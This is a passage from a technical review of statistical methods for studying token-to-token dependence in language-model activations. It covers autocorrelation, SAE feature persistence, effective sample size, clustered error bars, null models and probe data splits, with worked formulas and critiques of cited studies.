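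*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also models token dependence in Wikipedia articles and machine-written short stories as a power law in the lag. It measures dependence by the largest singular value of the token covariance matrix, which captures the strongest link between any pattern of tokens at one position and any pattern at the other. An opening bracket that predicts a closing one contributes to this value, but not to the autocorrelation, which is the matrix's trace and counts only matches of a token with itself. A power law in the singular value therefore does not guarantee one in the autocorrelation.

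Slow decay is also weak evidence of a tree. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) checked the argument's assumptions on parse trees of English and Japanese sentences. Dependence did not fade exponentially with tree distance, and the distance between words did not grow exponentially with tree distance, as it would if the trees were balanced. The larger hierarchy of paragraphs and sections might still satisfy the assumptions, but the annotated collections are too small to test this. In natural text, the shape of a correlation curve is therefore much safer evidence against a short-memory chain than for a hierarchy.

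### A language with known hidden variables

Cagnetta and Acevedo avoided this uncertainty by generating their own text with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial grammars. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) had used it in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* to study how much data a network needs to learn a language. Each sentence starts from one of 32 symbols. One of that symbol's eight rules replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after five rounds the sentence has 32 tokens. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so one can recover all 31 hidden symbols by working upwards from the tokens. The hidden symbols form levels, in which a pair variable produces two tokens, a four-token variable produces two pair variables, and so on up to the root.

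They trained a transformer with five blocks and 768 channels on 268 million sentences, four times over. Its final loss was within 0.033 nats per sentence of the lowest possible value, so it had learned the grammar almost perfectly. They regressed the activation at each layer and position on all 63 symbols of the tree at once. For each symbol, the regression gives a share of the activation's variance and a code, which is one vector for each value the symbol can take.

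Regressing the activation on all the symbols together is a stricter test than the usual linear probe, which predicts one variable from the activation. If an activation encoded only one token of a pair, a probe would still partly predict the pair variable, because that variable is correlated with the token. In the joint regression, the pair variable would get no share of the explained variance.

The codes follow the tree closely in the lower layers. Layer 0 encodes the current token. In layer 1, odd positions still encode mainly the current token, but even positions encode the pair variable they complete, which accounts for 89 to 99% of the variance. In layer 2, every fourth position encodes the four-token variable it completes.

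The model also keeps some of these codes after the variable is complete. In layer 3, the eight-token variable behind tokens 17 to 24 accounts for 90% of the variance at position 24, where its last token arrives. It still accounts for 79% at position 25, then fades to 2.6% by position 31. Lower-level variables show the same pattern over shorter spans. The model retains a completed variable while the tokens in the other half of its parent arrive, and largely drops it once the parent is complete. This makes sense for prediction, since a completed variable contains everything its tokens imply about later ones, and the completed parent then contains that information.

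The rule predicts where the autocorrelation should drop. Cagnetta and Acevedo used position 31, the last token the model reads, as the reference. Three completed variables are still relevant there:

| Hidden variable | Tokens it produces | Encoded from position | Lags it should affect | Share of layer-4 variance at position 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 29–30 | 30 | 1 | 17% |
| Four-token | 25–28 | 28 | 1–3 | 3.9% |
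| Eight-token | 17–24 | 24 | 1–7 | 1.3% |

The autocorrelation should therefore fall at lags 2, 4 and 8, and it does. In layer 4 it drops by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

These drops do not simply reproduce correlations among the tokens. Typical token correlations, measured from position 31, fall at lags 3, 7 and 15, where the closest shared ancestor moves up a level. According to *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), correlations in this model decay exponentially with distance in the tree, and with eight rules per symbol each further level of ancestor makes them about eight times smaller. From lag 7 on, they were also expected to be smaller than the sampling noise, even with 34 million test sentences. The positions of the drops are the best evidence in the study, because a vaguer account of "longer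 memory in deeper layers" would not predict them.

The height of the curve fits less well. Cagnetta and Acevedo estimate that the codes account for 55 to 95% of the layer-4 autocorrelation, depending on the lag. This estimate includes variables beyond the three in the table. Those three account for 74 to 83% at lags 4 to 7 but only 32 to 52% at lags 1 to 3, where variables still incomplete at position 31 add another 14 to 19%. Most of the remainder at these short lags comes from parts of the activation that depend on several symbols jointly, which a sum of separate codes cannot represent.

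A variable can contribute noticeably to the autocorrelation even if it accounts for little of the variance at one of the two positions. If its shares of the variance are $S$ and $S'$, it contributes at most $\sqrt{SS'}$, and reaches this limit only if its codes at the two positions point in the same direction. In layer 3, the eight-token variable accounts for 90% of the variance at position 24 and 2.6% at position 31, so it could contribute up to 0.15 to the autocorrelation at lag 7.

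The synthetic results support growth with depth only up to the third block. Layer 4 has the same steps as layer 3, but its autocorrelation is two to four times smaller over lags 1 to 7. Layer 5 has no steps, and at position 31 the upcoming token accounts for 31% of the variance and the current token for 7%. The experiment also covers only one grammar and one training run.

### Before and during training

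Before training, the model had learned no variables at all, yet its autocorrelation was not zero. It was positive and flat across lags, rising from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Cagnetta and Acevedo trace this to attention. An untrained attention block weights all earlier tokens almost equally, so it adds roughly their average to each activation. The averages over the first $s$ and the first $t$ tokens, with $s<t$, have $s$ tokens in common. If the tokens' vectors are independent and have length 1, the expected dot product of the two averages is

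$$\frac{s}{s\,t}=\frac{1}{t},$$

which does not depend on $s$ and hence not on the lag. A long flat tail can therefore arise from averaging alone.

Training removed most of this flat component and built the steps from short lags to long ones. The loss fell in stages, each corresponding to one more level of the tree. When the model had learned the four-token variables, only lag 1 stood out in layer 4. The plateau over lags 1 to 3 formed one stage later, and the plateau over lags 4 to 7 formed a stage after that, at first two to three and a half times too high. By Cagnetta and Acevedo's detailed account, then, each part of the curve appears one stage after the model discovers the corresponding variable, although their summary says the two happen together. They suggest that the model starts to carry a variable across positions only once it is learning the parent variable. Checking this would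 require fitting the codes at the intermediate stages.

The order is well supported. Cagnetta and Wyart derived it for this family of grammars. Each additional level makes the relevant correlation $m$ times weaker, where $m$ is the number of rules per symbol, while sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of sentences. Detecting the next level therefore takes $m^2$ times as much data, or 64 times as much with eight rules per symbol. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) reports the same progression from short to long range for a different hierarchical generator.

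### Feature persistence in natural text

Real text has no known tree, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used features from standard SAEs, whose training ignores token order, as stand-ins for hidden variables. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on WikiText and The Pile. For each layer, they took the 1,000 most active features, averaged each feature's persistence over its active runs, then took the mean or median across features. They compared this number with the summed autocorrelation, $\chi=\sum_\tau c(\tau)$, measured on 500 texts per corpus.

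To limit massive values, they clipped each text's channel values at the layer's 5th and 95th percentiles. Clipping acts on channels, so the result is no longer strictly independent of rotation. Without clipping, the curves for Gemma 2 9B decayed at the same rate and the layers kept the same order. A check on Qwen3 8B would have been more informative, since some of its texts contain a second massive token besides the first.

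Both $\chi$ and persistence rose with depth in every model, although persistence levelled off or dipped in the last quarter of the layers. The correlation between $\chi$ and mean persistence across a model's layers ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the model. For median persistence, the range was 0.50 to 0.93.

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers. For example, the numbers 1 to 13 correlate with their squares at 0.97. The comparison also used only every second layer, which leaves about six points for the 12-layer Pythia-160M. With six independent points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and neighbouring layers are far from independent.

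Persistence might also rise because features in deeper layers are active more often. A feature that is active at random on a fraction $f$ of tokens has an average run of $1/(1-f)$ tokens, or 1.05 for $f=0.05$. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested this in Gemma 2 2B by shuffling the token positions within each text, which preserves how often each feature is active but breaks up its runs. In the original order, mean persistence rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in later ones, but after shuffling it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Most of the increase therefore depends on token order.

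The same shuffle changes the interpretation of the autocorrelation. With the positions of a text in random order, the average dot product of two different activations is the same at every lag:

$$\lVert m\rVert^2-\frac{1}{T-1}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\lVert \delta_t\rVert^2.$$

Here $m$ is the text's sequence mean, computed after subtracting the positional means, and $\delta_t$ is what remains of the activation at $t$ after subtracting both the positional mean and $m$. The second term is very small for texts of a few hundred tokens. The shuffled curves were indeed flat, at a level that rose with depth, and the real-order curves approached a similar plateau at long lags. So the flat tail of the deepest layers comes from an offset shared by the whole text and does not measure gradual forgetting.

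Subtracting the sequence mean removes this plateau. The summed autocorrelation then grows through roughly the first half of the network and stays about level or declines slightly in the second half. The correlation between summed autocorrelation and persistence rose or stayed the same in every model except Gemma 2 9B. This is better evidence than the original correlation because both quantities now rise and then level off across layers, instead of just trending upward. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that concept autocorrelation measured through effects on the output is also largest in intermediate layers.

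The shared offset may still be informative, since a text's language and subject both contribute to it. It may also partly reflect the averaging found in untrained models. Shuffling stored activations cannot separate these sources, because it does not change the sequence mean.

In Gemma 2 2B, the average run of consecutive tokens on which a feature is active lasts less than two tokens, while the autocorrelation extends over dozens. Some features have much longer runs, but fewer than 1% in any layer average more than 25 tokens, even when single inactive tokens do not end a run. Either this minority accounts for most of the long-range similarity, or features that switch on and off many times in a text contribute much of it. Average run length cannot distinguish these cases, because a feature active on every other token has an average run length of 1 but still produces autocorrelation at every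 even lag.

### Removing persistent features

To link features to autocorrelation more directly, Cagnetta and Acevedo deleted features from the activations at the deepest layer with an available SAE. They selected 500 of the longest runs of the most persistent features. Within each run, they removed the feature's direction from every activation except the last, then recomputed the average dot product with the last one. The table gives the percentage reduction in this average, with the range over the two corpora.

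| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Active but not persistent | One feature, reference just after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2–3.9 | 5.8–7.5 | 59–68 | 0.0 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0–3.2 | 4.6–6.2 | 53 | 0.0 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 12–13 | 18–24 | 44–60 | 0.7 | 8.1–8.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2–4.4 | 4.4–5.6 | 64–68 | 0.0–0.1 | 1.8–2.1 |
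| Qwen3 8B | 6.8–7.3 | 10–20 | 66–68 | 0.1–0.2 | 3.8–4.2 |

The numbers follow from simple algebra. Let $a_t$ be the projection of the activation at $t$ onto the feature's direction, and let $e$ be the last position of the run. Deleting the direction at $t$ changes the dot product with the activation at $e$ by exactly

$$-a_t\,a_e.$$

An active feature normally has a positive projection, and the experiment selects runs in which the feature is active at both positions, so a decrease was almost certain and only its size is informative. A random direction in Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 channels, carries 0.03% of the dot product on average. One persistent feature carries about 100 times as much, which is a lot for one direction but still only 3% of the total.

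The comparison with features that are active but not persistent adds little. Such a feature is usually inactive by position $e$, so $a_e$ is small and the product is close to zero by construction. These features also had smaller projections when active. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, their median share of an activation's squared length was 0.29%, compared with 1.2% for persistent features. This difference is a factor of two in $a_t$, too little to explain the gap between 0.0 and 3%.

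The last column gives results for one token after the run, when the SAE no longer detects the feature. In Pythia-160M, deleting the feature's direction there still removes about two thirds as much autocorrelation as before. The proportion is more than half in Qwen3 8B and less than a sixth in Gemma 2 2B. In some models, activations therefore keep a sizeable component along the direction after the SAE stops detecting the feature. One possible reason is that the feature is still active but below the SAE's cut-off. Another is that the direction may overlap with the offset shared by the whole text, since the experiment subtracted only the layer's overall mean. In either case, it is safer to say that the directions of persistent features account for part of the autocorrelation than to attribute it to the features themselves.

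Deleting all active features leaves 32 to 56% of the autocorrelation. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this partly to imperfect SAE reconstructions.

These deletions change stored vectors, and the model does not run again afterwards, so the table does not measure the model's behaviour. Rerunning it with the edited vectors would not have helped much at this depth. In Gemma 2 9B the edits are at layer 41, after the last block, so no attention remains to carry a change from an earlier position to position $e$. With the text fixed, the model's prediction at $e$ would be exactly the same. The experiment shows which directions the similarity lies along, much as a variance decomposition would, but not whether the model uses them.

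### Variables that change direction

The autocorrelation can also miss a variable that lasts throughout a text. Suppose that a variable $z$ is either 1 or −1 for a whole text, each with probability one half, and that a model with two channels encodes it as $(z,0)$ at position 1 and as $(0,z)$ at position 2. The covariance matrix between the positions is

$$C_{1,2}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

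Its trace is zero, although either activation determines the other completely. If the model wrote $(-z,0)$ at position 2 instead, the autocorrelation would be −1. In a milder case from the synthetic language, tokens 30 and 31 belong to different pairs but depend on each other through the four-token variable above them. The trace for these two raw tokens is only one-sixth of the typical value at that distance in the tree, because of this grammar's particular rules. Low autocorrelation therefore doesn't prove that information has been lost.

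Reversals along a direction occur in a large model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to general yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious and tested the model on related questions, such as whether it experiences anything. By the end of the conversation, the answers they counted as factual lay further towards the "false" side than the non-factual ones, while answers to general science questions roughly kept their original order.

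This could mean that the model now encodes truth with the opposite sign for these questions. It could equally mean that the direction tracks what the current speaker would affirm, and that the conversation changed the speaker's role. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a role-playing explanation. In both cases the similarity along that direction would turn negative, so the autocorrelation would not distinguish a change in the encoding from a change in the value being encoded.

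Cagnetta and Acevedo propose comparing the trace with the full covariance matrix between positions, which would detect the variable in the two-channel example. However, estimates of the full matrix are much noisier. For two unrelated activations scaled to average squared length 1, the trace estimated from 500 texts scatters around zero, with a typical size of about 0.003 if the variance is spread evenly over 300 directions. The square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries is never negative, and its estimate from the same texts is about 0.045 even though the true value is zero.

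## Sample size and null models for dependent tokens

A thousand texts of 1,024 tokens give about a million activations at each layer. Standard formulas for error bars and significance tests treat each activation as an independent draw. But neighbouring activations share most of their inputs, and in deep layers they stay similar over dozens of tokens, so a new token usually adds much less information than a new text. Ignoring this dependence makes error bars too short and makes chance patterns look significant.

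### Effective sample size

Project the activations of an $n$-token text onto one direction, and let the resulting numbers have variance $\sigma^2$ and autocorrelation $\rho(h)$ at lag $h$. The variance of their average is the mean of all $n^2$ covariances between positions. If the tokens were independent, only the $n$ pairings of a position with itself would contribute, and the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Dependence adds $2(n-h)$ pairings at each lag $h$, each with covariance $\sigma^2\rho(h)$. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations whose average would vary just as much:

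$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)\rho(h)}.$$

This formula for the effective sample size is a general result about time series, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives it in the same form for repeated alerts. If the autocorrelation decays geometrically, $\rho(h)=\rho^h$, and the text is long, the formula simplifies to $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$.

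With a lag-one correlation of 0.8, a text of 1,024 tokens is equivalent to $1024\times0.2/1.8\approx114$ independent observations. If the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of 25 tokens, $\rho(h)=e^{-h/25}$, the same text is equivalent to only about 20. A million tokens would be equivalent to about 111,000 independent observations in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

Both cases assume that dependence fades within the text. This assumption fails in deep layers because the tokens of a text share an offset, which produces the flat tail in Cagnetta and Acevedo's curves. If every pair of tokens in a text has correlation $c$, the denominator becomes $1+(n-1)c$, which survey statisticians call the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish. With $c=0.1$, a text of 1,024 tokens is equivalent to 9.9 independent observations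 and an infinitely long one to 10, so beyond a certain length only adding more texts helps.

The offset matters when estimating an average over all texts. When estimating the mean of one particular text, the offset is part of the quantity being estimated, so only the decaying part of the autocorrelation affects the effective sample size. The effective sample size also varies between directions. A direction that responds to commas might yield nearly a thousand effective observations per text, while a direction for topic might yield ten.

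### Error bars

The simplest way to get reliable error bars is to resample whole texts, which doesn't require estimating $\rho(h)$. From $N$ texts, one draws $N$ with replacement, keeps all the tokens of each drawn text in order, and recomputes the statistic. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Keeping each text whole preserves the dependence between its tokens. With only one long text, such as a novel, one can resample blocks of consecutive tokens that are much longer than the timescale, but the interval then doesn't account for variation between texts.

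For an average, there is also a formula. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the value at token $i$ of text $c$, $\bar s$ the overall average and $n$ the total number of tokens. The clustered standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

Clustered standard errors sum the deviations within each text before squaring the total, so the deviations reinforce each other if they tend to have the same sign and largely cancel if they are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method for benchmark questions that come in groups and describes it as a sliding scale between treating each group as one observation and treating every question as independent.

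Both methods need a reasonable number of texts. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for clustered errors, and puts the false-positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8 to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts 5,200 model outputs in one of its test sets as 8 units because they came from only 8 distinct prompts. It notes that using the wrong unit narrows the interval without changing the estimate, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

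Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined how autocorrelation affects significance tests on statistics computed for each turn of 202 conversations between people and language models. Of 81 associations that were significant when all turns were pooled, 34 (42%) failed a correction that combined effective sample size with resampling of whole conversations. In held-out data, 57% of the associations that had passed the correction replicated, compared with 30% of those that had passed only the pooled test. Some of the 34 may be real but weak effects that failed the stricter test, so the 42% is not a rate of false findings. The study measured turns rather than activations, and its conversations were not independent of each other because they came from only five users.

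### Associations between slow series

Two unrelated series can look strongly correlated if both change slowly. Each then makes only a few independent excursions per text, and a few excursions easily line up by chance. For a correlation between series $x$ and $y$, the effective sample size depends on the product of their autocorrelations:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+2\sum_h\rho_x(h)\rho_y(h)}.$$

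*Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces this approach to Bartlett in 1935 and Quenouille in 1947. If the two series decay geometrically with lag-one correlations $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the result is $n(1-\alpha\beta)/(1+\alpha\beta)$. As both approach 1, *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) notes, the series are essentially a single observation. Here are the values for a text of 1,024 tokens, assuming roughly normal chance correlations:

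| | Independent tokens | Lag-one correlation 0.8 | Time constant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, mean | 1,024 | 114 | 20 |
| Effective sample size, correlation of two such series | 1,024 | 225 | 41 |
| Typical size of a chance correlation | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated pairs that pass an uncorrected 5% test | 5% | 36% | 70% |

If one of the series is constant within each text, like a document label, the formula reduces to the one for a mean. If either series is independent from token to token, no correction is needed. Schessl applies the formula for a mean throughout, which is right for constant labels but too strict for labels that change quickly.

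Chance correlations of this kind have a random sign, so they average out over many texts, but correlations from position effects do not. Two features that both become more active towards the end of a text will correlate positively in text after text, even if they have nothing else in common. Subtracting the positional mean from each series before computing the correlation removes this source of correlation.

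A good check is to pair one feature's series from one text with the other feature's series from a different text, position by position. Any remaining correlation cannot come from a link between the features within a text. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of this check in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, where they compared four methods on electrical brain recordings from 121 people listening to a story. Shuffling the samples of one series made it change much faster than the real one, so the range of chance correlations was far too narrow. Shifting a series circularly often left it nearly aligned with its original position, and the mean chance correlation was above zero. Geirnaert and colleagues require any such method to give a mean of zero. For activations, a nonzero mean across mismatched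 texts would be a sign that position effects remain.

### Autocorrelation in short texts

The autocorrelation of a slow series is also hard to estimate from short texts. The text with activations $(1,2)$, $(3,2)$ and $(5,5)$ had an autocorrelation of −0.11 at lag 1 after subtraction of its own mean. At lag 2, the dot product of the centred activations is −6. The average dot product over all three pairs of tokens is −7/3, which is −1/2 times the average squared length, 14/3. This ratio of −1/2 is the factor $-1/(T-1)$ from the formula for shuffled activations, and it depends only on the number of tokens $T$.

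Subtracting each text's own mean biases the estimated autocorrelation downward. The bias is negligible for independent tokens in a text of ordinary length, but for dependent tokens it is roughly $-1/n_{\text{eff}}$, which can be large. For example, with a time constant of 25 tokens, the true autocorrelation at lag 25 is 0.37. The average estimate is about 0.34 from texts of 1,024 tokens, but about 0.04 from texts of 128 tokens. A researcher with only the short texts would wrongly conclude that activations 25 tokens apart are almost uncorrelated.

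The estimated curve also has to fall below zero at some lag, so a zero crossing is not evidence that the true correlation changes sign. *Everything you wish to know about correlations but are afraid to ask* (2020) recommends repeating the estimate with series of different lengths until the curve stops changing at lags up to a few times the correlation time. Subtracting positional means computed from many texts avoids the bias but leaves each text's offset in the data. With texts of a fixed length, neither kind of centring can separate a constant offset from a correlation that decays over a distance much longer than the text.

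### Probes and data splits

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to classify 100 prompts, using one 8,192-channel activation per prompt. With so many more channels than examples, a probe can fit the training data perfectly whatever the labels are. The study therefore scored its probes only on held-out prompts and compared the scores with those from 200 reruns per layer on shuffled labels. If a probe uses many tokens per document and the label belongs to the document, the shuffle has to keep one label per document, because shuffling token by token would create labels that vary within a document, unlike the real ones.

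Covariance matrices have a related problem. Five texts of 1,024 tokens give 5,120 activations, which is normally enough to make a covariance matrix over 4,096 channels invertible. But if every direction has a time constant of 25 tokens, these activations carry only about as much information as 200 independent ones. Many of the estimated eigenvalues will be far too small, and a method that inverts the matrix will greatly exaggerate those directions. Even the equivalent of one independent activation per channel would require about 100 such texts. With fewer texts, adding a constant to the matrix's diagonal is an alternative to reducing the number of dimensions.

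If tokens are split at random between training and test data, almost every test token has close neighbours in the training data, which can inflate a probe's test accuracy. Splitting by document prevents this. Suppose that 20 documents receive random labels. Their 20 offsets are almost certainly linearly independent in a space of thousands of channels, so a probe can learn which offset goes with which label. It may then score well above chance on held-out tokens from the same documents, but it will score 50% on new documents.

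No study seems to have measured how much such leakage between tokens of one document inflates probe accuracy in language models, or how many false positives it produces. The closest evidence comes from examples that share most of their text. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge, using pairs of examples that were two versions of one item with opposite labels. When a random split separated the partners, accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance, because each test example closely resembled a training example with the other label. Keeping partners together raised accuracy to 56%, so leakage can also lower a score. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps pairs together for the same reason.

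Overlap between training and test data can also have a small effect. *PRISM* (2026) audited the released data and code of a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem trained on Qwen3-32B to detect whether the model is aware of being tested. Of the 685 positive test examples, 194 appeared word for word in the training data, and 676 of the 1,370 test examples were paired with an example in the training data. A classifier that used only the words of each sentence scored 96.5% with these leaks and 96.0% without them. *PRISM* did not repeat the comparison on activations.

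In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) used GPT2-XL activations to predict the brain activity of people reading short passages. Splitting the data by passage instead of at random nearly reversed the ranking of the layers. The layers' scores under the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in two experiments. Under random splits, GPT2-XL did worse than predictors that encoded only a sentence's passage and which sentences were near it. A predictor can therefore score highly using document identity alone, though the size of this effect may not carry over to probes because the brain recordings are themselves autocorrelated.

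If a single long document must supply both training and test data, each part should be a contiguous block, with a gap of several timescales between the two. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for predicting brain data, found that using contiguous blocks lowered inflated scores and that trimming their boundaries lowered them further.

### Choosing a null model

A null model shows what a statistic would look like if some property of interest were absent. Each null model removes different properties, so a difference from the real data has a different meaning in each case:

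| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | A difference shows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens shuffled before the model reads them | Trained model, tokens of each text | Word order, typical activations | The statistic depends on having ordinary text |
| Stored activations shuffled within each text | Every activation, sequence mean | Order and position | The statistic depends on order or position |
| Similarities averaged at each lag | Average similarity at each lag | Variation with position | Similarity at a given lag varies with position |
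| Random directions | Activations and labels | The choice of direction | The chosen direction beats an arbitrary one |
| Untrained weights | Architecture and text | Everything learned | Training changed the statistic |

*Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) used two null models to study why related words come in bursts. Randomly permuted tokens did not reproduce the bursts, which rules out the vocabulary alone as an explanation. A sequence with the same long-range memory in its word-frequency ranks did not reproduce them either, so that kind of memory is also ruled out.

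**The two kinds of shuffling.** Suppose that a text is a random string of the values $1$ and $-1$, and that a layer adds the previous token's value to each token, $x_t=e_t+e_{t-1}$. Neighbouring activations share one of their two terms, so the autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.5. Shuffling the tokens before running the layer gives another random string, and the autocorrelation is again 0.5. Shuffling the stored activations brings it close to 0, because this removes the order that the layer created from a text that had none. In the earlier two-token language, the order comes from the text, so either shuffle brings the layer-0 autocorrelation of 0.8 close to 0.

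*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found that shuffling single words of the input activated more SAE features than shuffling longer chunks. A statistic may therefore change after shuffling because the activations have become unusual rather than because it depends on token order. Fernando and Guitchounts avoided moving the attention sink by leaving the start token in place. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) shuffled 1,024-token prompts in blocks of different sizes. This preserves word order within each block and can show over what distance order matters.

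Shuffling stored activations has no such effect on the vectors, but it scatters any remaining massive values over random positions.

**Stationary surrogates.** Lubana and colleagues use the term "surrogate" for two different constructions. For their measure of dimension, they shuffle the stored activations within each text. Every position then contains the same mixture of activations, so the measure must be flat across positions apart from noise. Comparing the original activations with the shuffled ones therefore tests whether positions differ. It does not test whether tokens within a text depend on each other, because the measure compares different texts at the same position.

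For autocorrelation, they start from the matrix $S$ of similarities between all pairs of positions and replace each diagonal by its mean:

$$\tilde S_{ij}=\frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=1}^{T-k}S_{t,t+k},\qquad k=|i-j|.$$

The new matrix may not correspond to any possible series. For example, if a text has one channel and the activations 1, 1, −1, 1, the average similarities are −1/3 at lag 1, 0 at lag 2 and 1 at lag 3. Tokens 1 and 4 would then have similarity 1, so they would have to be identical, but their similarities to token 2 would differ (−1/3 and 0).

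The averaged matrix has no variation along its diagonals, whereas a finite sample from a truly stationary process would, so the real data will always differ from it and only the size of the difference is informative. One alternative is to remove the first token and circularly shift each text by its own random amount. All positions then have the same statistics apart from sampling noise, and the order within each text is preserved except where its end meets its start. The shift works here because the aim is to remove position effects, not to break the alignment between two series.

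**Random directions.** High-dimensional space offers less protection against accidental success than one might expect. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations of two groups and $\Sigma$ the covariance within them. Along a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the gap between the projected means is typically about $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt d$, and the standard deviation within the groups is about $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/d}$. The dimension cancels, leaving a typical separation of

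$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}$$

standard deviations. A common score for such separations is the AUC, the probability that a random member of one group has a higher projection than a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5. If $\lVert\delta\rVert$ equals $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$ and the projections are roughly normal, 95% of random directions will have an AUC between 0.08 and 0.92.

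Yen found almost exactly this range, 0.09 to 0.91, at the last layer when comparing 108 claims where the model had corrected a false year to 62 where it had copied the error. The trained probe scored 0.98. After correction for testing 21 layers, that score was significant against random directions drawn evenly from the whole space ($p=0.02$), but not against directions drawn with the covariance of the claims' own activations ($p=0.15$). Directions of the second kind lie more often along those in which the activations vary a lot, and their scores spread more widely. A study that reports only the first comparison may overstate the evidence for its probe.

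**Untrained weights.** An untrained model's activations still carry a good deal of information about its input. Feghhi and colleagues found that untrained GPT2-XL predicted brain activity surprisingly well, but added nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already predicted. The activations encode position because the model's position vectors are distinct even before training. They encode length because the activation function in the first feed-forward block gives every token a positive average component, which accumulates when activations are summed over a sentence. Results also vary between random initialisations, so a single untrained network is a poor baseline. In one of the two experiments, the best layer was layer 0 for six of ten initialisations, layer 1 for three and layer 19 for one.

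## Dimension, curvature and change along the context

Lubana and colleagues built their surrogates to test whether language-model activations are stationary. They ran Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on texts from the Pile and measured how similar an activation is to earlier ones, how many directions the activations of different texts occupy, and how much of an activation the preceding ones can reproduce. The first two measurements are good evidence that the statistics change with position, but they don't identify the cause. The third result, that the preceding activations can reproduce 80% of an activation, is not evidence for or against stationarity and is hard to interpret without a better baseline.

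### Similarity and dimension by position

For the first measurement, Lubana and colleagues took evenly spaced positions and computed the cosine similarity between the activation at each position and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In both models, the similarity at a given lag differed noticeably between positions, which is evidence against stationarity. They call these similarities autocorrelations but don't mention centring the activations, so any mean shared across the texts contributes to them.

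The second measurement compares different texts at the same position $t$. It has four steps:

1. Take the activations at position $t$ from $M$ texts and scale each to length 1.
2. Compute the dot product for every pair of different texts, and square it.
3. Average the squares over all pairs.
4. Take the reciprocal.

As a formula,

$$D_t=\frac{M(M-1)}{\sum_{m\neq n}\big(x_t^{(m)}\cdot x_t^{(n)}\big)^2}.$$

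If the activations spread their squared length evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the average squared dot product is $1/k$, and the estimate, its reciprocal, is $k$. Suppose two texts have the activation $(1,0)$ and two have $(0,1)$. Two of the six pairs have a dot product of 1 and the others have 0, so the average square is 1/3 and the estimate is 3. The correct value is 2, so the small sample gives an overestimate. With a thousand texts split the same way, the estimate is 2.00.

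Lubana and colleagues call $D_t$ an intrinsic dimension but also identify it as an effective rank, which is the better name. Intrinsic dimension usually means the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small neighborhood. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each of them, but an effective rank of 2.

The effective rank rose steadily with position in both models but stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the stored activations within each text. They conclude that activations become "denser" and that the number of concepts needed to explain them varies with context.

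A simpler explanation is possible, because the formula does not subtract the mean. Suppose that the mean over texts accounts for a share $a$ of the squared length, and that the rest spreads evenly over 100 other directions. The average squared dot product is then

$$a^2+\frac{(1-a)^2}{100}.$$

If $a$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 along the text, the effective rank rises from 4.0 to 10.5, even though the activations vary in the same 100 directions throughout. The same fall would lower the uncentred cosine similarity of unrelated tokens from about 0.5 to 0.3, so a shrinking mean alone could change both measurements. The shuffled surrogate cannot rule this out, because shuffling also evens out the means across positions. Subtracting the positional mean before step 1 would show whether the shrinking mean is responsible.

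Some of the rise is also unavoidable, because the effective rank at the first position is exactly 1 when every text begins with the same start token.

### Can the past reproduce 80% of an activation?

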